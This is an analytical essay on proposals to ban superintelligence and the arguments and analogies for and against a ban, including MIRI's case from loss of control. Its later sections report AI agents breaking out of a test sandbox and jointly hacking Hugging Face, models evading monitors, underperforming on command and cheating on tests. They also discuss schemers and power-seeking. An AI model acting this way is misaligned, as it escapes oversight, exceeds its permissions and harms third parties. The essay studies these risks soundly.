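# Whether catastrophic risk justifies banning superintelligence: the arguments and the analogies

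## The proposals to ban superintelligence, and how analogies enter the argument

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed prohibiting it. The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. Its signatories call "for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the project has "strong public buy-in".

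Both conditions must hold before the prohibition could end, so neither scientific consensus on safety nor public support would be enough alone. The text does not specify who would certify the consensus, how public buy-in would be measured, or how the prohibition would be enforced. It states a position, and anyone who wanted to turn it into law would have to add these provisions.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies present AI systems. The list also has five Nobel laureates, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Fortune (2025)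 put the number of signatories at launch at more than 1,000. It later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The breadth of the list is good evidence that people in more than one political camp share the worry about superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that the worry is correct, since most of the famous signatories have no special knowledge of whether anyone could control a superintelligence. The signatures of Hinton, Bengio and a few others provide most of the list's evidence on that question.

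News reports described the statement as a call for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, disagreed: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." In his view, it merely requires adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a ban, but it also depends on whether and when people expect the two conditions to be met. The prohibition looks like a safety standard to someone who expects scientists to solve the safety problem soon, but it looks permanent to someone who expects them never to agree.

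Alongside the statement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Only 5% wanted companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible, while 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. Some 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever do so. For "expert-level" AI, a less advanced stage, 40% wanted a halt until developers could show safety and control, and a further 17% wanted it never to exist.

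These figures show that the second condition, public buy-in, was nowhere near met in the autumn of 2025, but they are less clear about what people wanted instead. The 64% combines respondents who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with respondents who would never accept it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure appears to be the remainder after the 5%, which would count anyone undecided as an opponent. Respondents also liked regulation "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment, about as much as they liked heavy regulation in general. They did not have to choose between that model, in which a regulator approves products one at a time, and a prohibition. A campaigning organisation commissioned the poll, and the institute itself asked independent researchers to run more such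 surveys.

### What the prohibition is meant to prevent

The statement's preamble lists many worries, from unemployment and lost liberties to national security and human extinction. The argument for a ban rests mostly on the worst of these, because governments already have milder tools for dealing with job losses and threats to privacy. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide their own future. Politicians usually apply a looser standard. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban in the US Congress, has warned of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Another Chernobyl would fall far below the threshold, and a pandemic could reach it only if it were much deadlier than any in modern times.

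Advocates of a ban stress loss of control more than any other route to catastrophe. In this scenario, AI systems pursue ends their makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them. In September 2026 the British minister for AI told Parliament that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had that summer taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The incidents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. They fit the first part of the definition, but they do not establish that people were unable to intervene.

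Any claim about how far the second half might follow is a forecast. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces part of a letter that the AI Security Institute sent to the British Prime Minister in November 2026. The institute stressed the uncertainty but thought AI might keep gaining abilities faster than people learn to supervise and restrain it. An official body therefore treated loss of control as a real possibility, though it did not give a probability or recommend a ban.

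Catastrophe and loss of control can also occur separately. A terrorist group could cause a catastrophe by using an obedient AI to design a pathogen, without any loss of control. An AI agent that nobody could switch off might only waste electricity. A ban aimed at loss of control would therefore not necessarily prevent misuse, although some of the proposals try to cover both.

### Five strengths of restriction

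Politicians and journalists use "ban", "moratorium" and "pause" loosely. People who seem to disagree about whether to restrict AI often disagree only about how strongly to restrict it. The main options, from strongest to weakest, are as follows.

| Restriction | What it forbids | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Developing superintelligence at all | Nothing in the rule itself; only repeal |
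| Conditional ban | Developing superintelligence for now | Stated conditions, such as scientific consensus on safety |
| Pause | Some AI development, for a limited time | A date, or the arrival of rules |
| Licensing | Development or release without an authority's approval | Approval, one system at a time |
| Voluntary slowing | Nothing; companies hold back by choice | The company's own judgement |

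The order is approximate. A pause on all advanced AI would disrupt the industry far more in its first week than a permanent ban on superintelligence, because it would stop systems that companies are building now. A licensing authority that refused every application, or a conditional ban whose conditions nobody could meet, would amount to a ban.

The options are easier to tell apart by who has to prove what. Under licensing, a developer has to persuade an authority that a particular system is acceptable. A conditional ban of the October 2025 kind requires more, since scientists in general have to agree about the technology and the public has to want it. Under a pause, the government has to write the rules before the pause can end. Under voluntary slowing, each company judges its own systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*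 lists several such voluntary promises. Meta promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their systems outran their ability to operate them safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsors the ban with Sanders, objects that no other industry sets safety limits by its own tolerance for risk.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

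Early public appeals asked for less than a ban. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The blogger thezvi starts a history of such statements with this letter in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The letter received over 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, but the laboratories did not pause.

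Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, issued a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it comfortably because it proposed no policy. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents the October 2025 statement as building on these earlier letters. The 2025 statement does share their worry, but it went well beyond them in what it proposed, which was to prohibit superintelligence itself, with no time limit, until somebody could show that the danger was under control.

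In Britain the idea moved from open letters into Parliament. On 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords urged the government to acknowledge the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil, and champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems and create powers to monitor and control work that might lead to them.

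Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, describes a letter of 11 September from more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers. They asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Sobel cites a larger coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but that group supports ControlAI's call for binding regulations on the most powerful AI, which commits its members to less than a ban.

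The government refused to back Sobel's bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers remained open to narrower measures against risks to national security. Without government support, the bill's prospects are poor. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills from individual members very rarely become law, mainly for lack of parliamentary time. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November. That debate probably did not happen, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate due on 19 November as the first. The bill had not become law by early December.

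By then Burnham had adopted much of the campaigners' language but not their proposed ban. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, announced the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and a plan for a G20 agreement on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. None of the four explicitly bans building superintelligence. A supporter of the ban could argue that the principle of human control already implies one if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but the government has not drawn that conclusion.

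In March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez proposed a pause on building AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). On 3 September, Sanders went further and announced, with Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the two unveiled on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

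The Sanders-Casar bill combines three of the five restrictions. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this to include both systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks and systems able to disempower humanity. The bill would also immediately pause advanced AI, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations in total. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a licence, in the form of a charter from the department, to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans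 before development and obtain final approval before public release.

The department would also monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence anywhere.

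Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill but that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Rival bills in Congress rely on licensing alone. As of early December 2026, the Sanders-Casar bill had not become law. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in the first days of January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

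### Where the analogies come in

Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so people on every side of this dispute reason from things they know. Sanders compares the industry to a car racing towards a cliff, whose driver ought to brake. Casar says that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The sponsors justify the 20-year sentence by its similarity to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Trump speaks of a race with China. Each comparison implies a policy, so comparing AI to a food truck supports inspections, while comparing it to a race supports not slowing down.

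Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, studied this effect in *AI is Like…* (2023), a survey of 55 analogies for AI and some of their implications for policy. Maas also reviewed earlier disputes over the internet in which the choice of analogy materially affected the regulation that followed. Analogies can have this effect because they determine which facts seem important before anyone has argued that they are. People who think of AI as a kind of drug will naturally ask what trials it has passed, while those who think of it as a kind of weapon will ask who else has it.

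The same analogy can support opposite policies. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over many others and now pervades government and media discussion of AI. Some people who use it want to copy the effort to contain nuclear weapons, and look to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or want a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress drew on the effort to build the bomb, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first. The analogy cannot settle which effort to copy, so the choice must rest on some further argument, which is often left unstated.

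Written out in full, an argument from analogy for a ban looks like this:

1. Society was right to restrict some known thing, and was right because that thing had certain features.
2. Superintelligence would have the same features.
3. There is no relevant difference between the two, meaning a difference that removes the reason for carrying the conclusion across.
4. So society should restrict superintelligence too.

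Debaters usually spend their time on the second step, listing resemblances. The steps before and after it tend to be weaker. The old restriction may have been a mistake, or right for some other reason, and there may be a difference between the cases that matters more than all the resemblances together.

An argument by analogy can be bad even when the resemblance is real. Suppose a landlord forbids candles in a block of flats because an open flame can burn the building down, and a neighbour argues that the landlord should forbid gas cookers for the same reason. Cookers do have open flames that could burn the building down, but they also have a valve that cuts off the flame, and tenants need them to make dinner. Tenants leave candles burning on window sills and could easily manage without them. These differences are relevant because they bear on the reason for the rule, unlike the fact that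 cookers are made of steel and candles of wax.

The cooker also shows that one comparison can contain several distinct claims. The cooker may well be as dangerous as a candle, but it does not follow that the landlord should ban it, since danger is only one of the things that bear on that decision. The comparison therefore holds for danger but not for the case for a ban. Whether a ban would work is a separate question. A ban on cookers makes less sense than a ban on candles, but it would be easier to enforce, because a cooker is hard to miss on an inspection while a candle fits in a drawer.

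Arguments that compare superintelligence with something else conflate three claims. The danger claim is that superintelligence is as dangerous as the thing it is compared with. The ban claim is that governments should prohibit it, as they did or should have done with that thing. The feasibility claim is that governments could agree on a ban, verify compliance, and enforce it, as in the earlier case. The one-sentence 2023 statement that listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war made only the danger claim, so executives who were building advanced AI could sign it without contradicting themselves.

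Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, makes all three claims in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Browne holds that superintelligence is a threat on the scale of nuclear war, that states should therefore prohibit it, and that they should in principle be able to agree on this because none of them gains from a technology that nobody can control. Browne also points out that a nuclear weapon is an instrument and cannot copy itself, improve itself or resist being shut down, as a superintelligence could. If that is right, it strengthens the danger claim, but it does not strengthen the feasibility claim, which depends on factors such as whether inspectors could find the relevant machines and whether rival governments would let them in.

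The comparisons to genies, alien visitors, nuclear weapons and technologies that governments have banned in the past therefore each need three separate tests, and passing one does not mean passing the others. The same applies to the comparisons that opponents of a ban prefer, such as electricity or the jet engine. Opponents argue that society was right not to prohibit those things, that superintelligence resembles them, and that society should therefore not prohibit it either. This argument has the same form as the argument for a ban, so it also needs a third step.

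When an analogy fails, its conclusion is unproved but may still be true. The landlord might have a good reason to remove the gas cookers that has nothing to do with candles, such as a leaking pipe. Similarly, there might be a good case for banning superintelligence that uses no analogy and relies only on what researchers know about how AI systems acquire their aims and how far people can correct them.

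## The argument from loss of control to prohibition

The main case for a ban begins with how AI systems acquire their aims, although its proponents often use analogies to explain it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case most bluntly in a 2025 book whose title states its conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. MIRI's essay *The Problem* goes through the reasoning step by step. Colleagues wrote it independently of the book, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the group that drafted the British bill, gave general readers a shorter version in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

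In numbered steps, the argument is as follows.

1. Companies can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. Present methods cannot reliably give it the aims its makers intend.
3. With the wrong aims, it would have both a reason and the ability to disempower people.
4. Nobody could undo the harm.
5. No measure weaker than a prohibition would be enough to prevent it.
6. So governments should prohibit superintelligence.

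Premise 2 describes misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. The first four premises together make up the danger claim, and premise 5 is the step from danger to a ban.

Most of the disagreement is about the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, who include many prominent AI researchers. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. The two sides disagreed most about forecasts and about what causes what, less about values, and rarely about present facts. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the finding helps explain why new evidence about today's systems seldom changes anyone's mind.

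### Whether superintelligence could arrive soon

MIRI believes premise 1 because it sees nothing special about the human level of intelligence. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, whereas a company can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing far better than any human in three days, without training on any human games. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering. It also expects what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making further improvements. In 2025, MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

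Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, replied to Miotti in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He doubts that it means much to speak of AI exceeding human intelligence, because intelligence is a collection of different competences that nobody can measure on one scale. He accepts that AI systems may improve themselves but denies that the process can run away, since virtually every process of improvement reaches a limit. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but can't make it fetch the page before the user asks for it.

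Neither point weakens premise 1 much. A machine could outdo the best people at chip design, military planning and persuasion even if nobody combines those skills into one number. The browser becomes a hundred times faster before it reaches a limit. Premise 1 requires only that the limit for AI is well above the human level, and Kaplan gives no reason to think it is lower. The objection works better against the idea that self-improvement would be sudden or endless, which is not part of premise 1.

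From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, giving outsiders a first look at how fast the feedback loop might already be running. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that help from AI explained about 80% of the acceleration.

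The estimate is rough. Scores on the main index, which combines many tests, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the evaluators included other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

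Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling in the rate of AI progress would imply. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour (L) and compute for experiments (C). Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to L^0.5 × C^0.5. With C fixed, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates about ten times the labour, as if Anthropic's researchers did ten days' work each day. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which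 the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

AI may account for less of the acceleration than this suggests. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so their employer has reason to buy more chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula, L^0.55 × C^0.45. If a company doubles both inputs, its progress doubles, but 45% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the chips. Subtracting the chips' contribution brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This matters because a feedback loop that needs ever more chips can go no faster than a company can buy and power them.

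Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. On balance, METR's findings make "perhaps soon" more plausible than it was a year earlier, but they do not show that the trend will continue all the way to superintelligence.

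### Why developers cannot simply write in the aims

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it goes wrong they can look for the faulty line. The AI models behind chatbots consist of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. A training program runs the model on enormous amounts of data, scores its output, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the data and the scoring rule, but they do not choose what the finished model will pursue, and they mostly cannot work it out by inspecting the numbers. Miotti cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

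MIRI argues that training controls behaviour much better than it controls aims. A scoring rule can reward only what a model does, and models with quite different aims may behave identically during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who like sugar. That taste led our ancestors to good food, but now it draws us to sweets. An AI might similarly acquire a stand-in for what its trainers wanted that fits the training data but diverges from their wishes in new situations.

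Researchers distinguish choosing a good goal to train for (outer alignment) from getting the model to adopt that goal (inner alignment). MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental because, in its view, developers cannot yet make a model adopt any particular goal. The common worry that an AI would take a badly worded wish too literally is about outer alignment.

Human supervision is another weak point. A common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that human raters approve of. It works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, which they could not do for plans they could not understand. OpenAI said in 2023 that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

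Kaplan rejects talk of AI having its own goals, arguing that computers have no goals beyond what people instruct them to do. A superintelligent AI would, in Kaplan's view, wait for input, and doing anything else would be a bug. But MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour without mentioning desires or feelings, as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish presumably wants nothing, yet it works around the obstacles its opponent creates. AI companies are trying to build systems that do the same on long practical tasks, because such systems are useful.

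On bugs, Kaplan and MIRI may be describing the same event in different words. If a system much more capable than people were pursuing an outcome nobody intended, calling that a bug would not make the system easier to stop. It is unclear whether AI bugs would take this form or the more familiar form of crashes and nonsensical output.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack premise 2 more directly, in essays that the blogger SE Gyges quotes in *Against Doom & Pause AI*. They argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* that even superhuman AI will "remain much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future", and that each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next. The comparison with humans has some merit, because a developer can copy a model, put it in the same situation a thousand times, and alter the numbers inside it, and no employer can do any of that to an employee.

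MIRI replies that access to a model's internals helps only those who can interpret them, and that employees are not smarter than everyone who supervises them. It also thinks it unsound to rely on AI systems to align their successors when nobody has aligned the first ones. Much therefore depends on whether the early generations are under control or only seem to be.

Belrose and Pope also replied to the counting argument, which the safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later, because there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers. A schemer could have almost any ultimate aim, whereas a non-schemer must have a benign one. Belrose and Pope answer that the count is not evidence, because using it that way assumes something about how training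 selects among the possibilities. Gyges likens the argument to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because most possible proteins do not work. The same reasoning would show that autocomplete is impossible, since nearly all possible continuations of a sentence are gibberish.

This reply succeeds against a pure counting argument, and MIRI comes close to making one when it compares humanity's prospects to a lottery in which most tickets lose. But the argument from evolution concerns which aims a process of selection tends to favour, so the reply does not answer it. Beren Millidge, whom Gyges also quotes, is hopeful about what training favours. Millidge argues that human values are fairly simple to learn because people discuss them so much in the text that models train on, and thinks standard research has a good chance of solving alignment for agents like today's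 within ten years. However, a model that has learned what people value may not pursue it, and Millidge's forecast does not cover superintelligence.

### How far people can control present models

Developers who cannot guarantee a model's aims can still watch what it does and stop it in time. They commonly use a second AI system to review the model's actions and often its written reasoning. This fallback may be getting weaker. The AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that "alignment is not solved" and that several properties that monitoring depends on were weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found some of these properties weakening faster than expected.

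A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main results of two tests. The first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its reasoning, because a monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. In the second, researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

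The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The researchers had also told it to escape, and they were testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result is good evidence that models are becoming more able to evade a monitor, but not that they are inclined to.

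A year earlier the institute's findings had been more reassuring. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described a roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards between model generations. Testers took minutes to find a general way around the older model's safety rules and several hours to find one for the newer model, though they still found some way around the rules of every system. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute had found that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously or that they tried to copy themselves. The 40-fold figure is mainly about misuse, since it measures how long a model can resist a hostile user, and a model could do that for a long time while having the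 wrong aims.

Unprompted misbehaviour is now better documented. In one cyber test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert at AISI, though it did no damage. In August 2026 AISI reported a worse incident, in which agents taking a cyber test went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its security before resuming most of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So premise 2 is well supported for present models if "reliably" means something close to a guarantee, but it is much less clear how badly the methods would fail for a superintelligence.

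### From a wrong aim to disempowerment

Premise 3 is based on what would help an AI achieve its aims, and does not assume that it would hate people or enjoy power. Suppose an AI plans well and has some unintended long-term aim. Almost whatever the aim is, the AI is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off or changes the aim, and if it has more money, computing power and influence. A capable AI will therefore tend to seek these things as means. People would be in its way, because they could shut it down or build a rival, and because they use land and energy that it could use for something else. MIRI concludes that developers can predict conflict without knowing which wrong aim the AI has.

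Some optimists cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party that is better at everything can still gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, and that people did not keep trading with horses after inventing the car.

On ability, MIRI asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal humans, and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that they could not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make the weekly shopping a hundred times faster. It still expects better technology to decide the conflict, as it would between a modern army and a medieval one. This is the most speculative part of the argument,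 because the effect of faster thinking on the pace of engineering is an empirical question and nobody has observed anything close to the case MIRI describes.

Gyges thinks the physical needs of AI rule out the most dramatic version of this story, which people who worried about AI before 2022 often imagined: a "brain in a box in a basement" that would improve itself to superintelligence before anyone noticed. Training modern AI takes too much electricity and computing hardware to be done in a basement. Perhaps five companies do frontier research, so there are a handful of places to worry about instead of thousands. Gyges concedes that much more efficient chips or algorithms would bring the worry back.

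Anyone who expected doom mainly because of the basement scenario should consider it less likely. But the objection does not apply to an AI that becomes dangerous inside a company's own data centre, where it already has the chips and electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore drop the basement scenario and keep premise 3. Miotti sees the size of data centres as an advantage because it would make a ban easier to monitor.

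Both camps cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents got out and, over several days, jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts an online library of AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated to pursue goals none could have achieved alone. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer that credits its figures to METR, adds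 that the data covered 1,206 agents. At least twenty of them had written in their reasoning about whether they should take part. Three had considered warning humans, but the investigators found no evidence that any agent tried to.

Kaplan, writing the day after the story became widely known, took it as proof that AI has no goals of its own. OpenAI had disabled the relevant safeguards and told its model to look for advanced attacks. The model broke out to cheat on the test, finished its task, reported the results and did nothing else. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and both companies fixed the flaws.

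Most of this is compatible with premise 3, which is about means. The agents gained access to systems that their operators had meant to keep from them, because the access was useful for their assigned task. They did not need goals of their own to do this. The investigation also found hundreds of agents working together, whereas Kaplan had described a single program cheating on a test. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were trying to gain lasting power or to prevent OpenAI from shutting them down. The incident is fair evidence that capable agents may use harmful means to an ordinary end, but very little evidence that AI could disempower humanity.

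### Why the first serious mistake might be the last

Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is stronger. MIRI argues that this stops working once an AI can prevent people from correcting it. Developers would have to get its aims right on the "first critical try", because they could not try again after a failure.

Testing an AI beforehand would help less than one might hope, because a misaligned AI would have a reason to behave well until misbehaving could succeed. Similarly, if a candidate for high office knows that examiners are watching, they learn little about how the candidate would use real power from seeing the candidate play a board game fairly.

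Opponents doubt that there will be one decisive moment. Koçak and colleagues compare two of Fridman's guests, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects developers to build AI gradually and find countermeasures as they go, such as personal AI assistants that filter out other AI systems' attempts at manipulation. Yampolskiy thinks there is no second chance with existential risks. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures.

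Millidge, in a passage that Gyges quotes, uses control theory to make the gradual picture more precise. Control theory is the branch of engineering behind autopilots, and it deals with systems that drift and need constant adjustment. If developers could keep measuring and correcting an AI as it improved itself, its aims would not have to be perfect at the start. But this works only while people can still measure the AI accurately and correct it, and AISI's recent findings suggest that accurate measurement is becoming harder.

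So far people have recovered from the incidents of 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This record supports LeCun's view for present systems. We cannot tell from it whether people would recover from the failure of a much stronger system, because none exists yet.

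Losing control of one system would not by itself make premise 4 true. If a single AI in a single data centre stopped following instructions, its operators could cut the power. The harm would be permanent only if the AI had already spread elsewhere, or if people had come to depend on it too heavily to turn it off. MIRI thinks such dependence is becoming more likely as AI becomes more integrated into the economy.

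### From danger to prohibition

Someone could accept the first four premises and still oppose a ban. Miotti defends premise 5 by arguing that pre-release tests and export controls do not match the threat, because a superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives, not a tool. Even if a scientist found a way to control it, another company or country could rush ahead without using that method. MIRI adds that a cautious project's decision to halt would not stop an incautious one. It wants governments to begin by creating an "off switch", meaning the ability to locate frontier AI projects and shut them down.

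These are good reasons to think that voluntary or purely national measures would leave gaps, but they do not show that a ban would leave smaller ones. In an essay that Gyges quotes, the policy writer Leicht grants a relatively high level of risk for the sake of argument, but maintains that pauses would probably sabotage progress towards safe AI. Leicht also expects the campaigns for pauses to fail, and argues that their failure would make the politics of AI worse. Someone else might accept that present methods are inadequate but expect researchers to find better ones by working on advanced systems under licence. Miotti could not answer either objection with more evidence of misalignment, and would have to compare the likely results of a ban with those of the alternatives.

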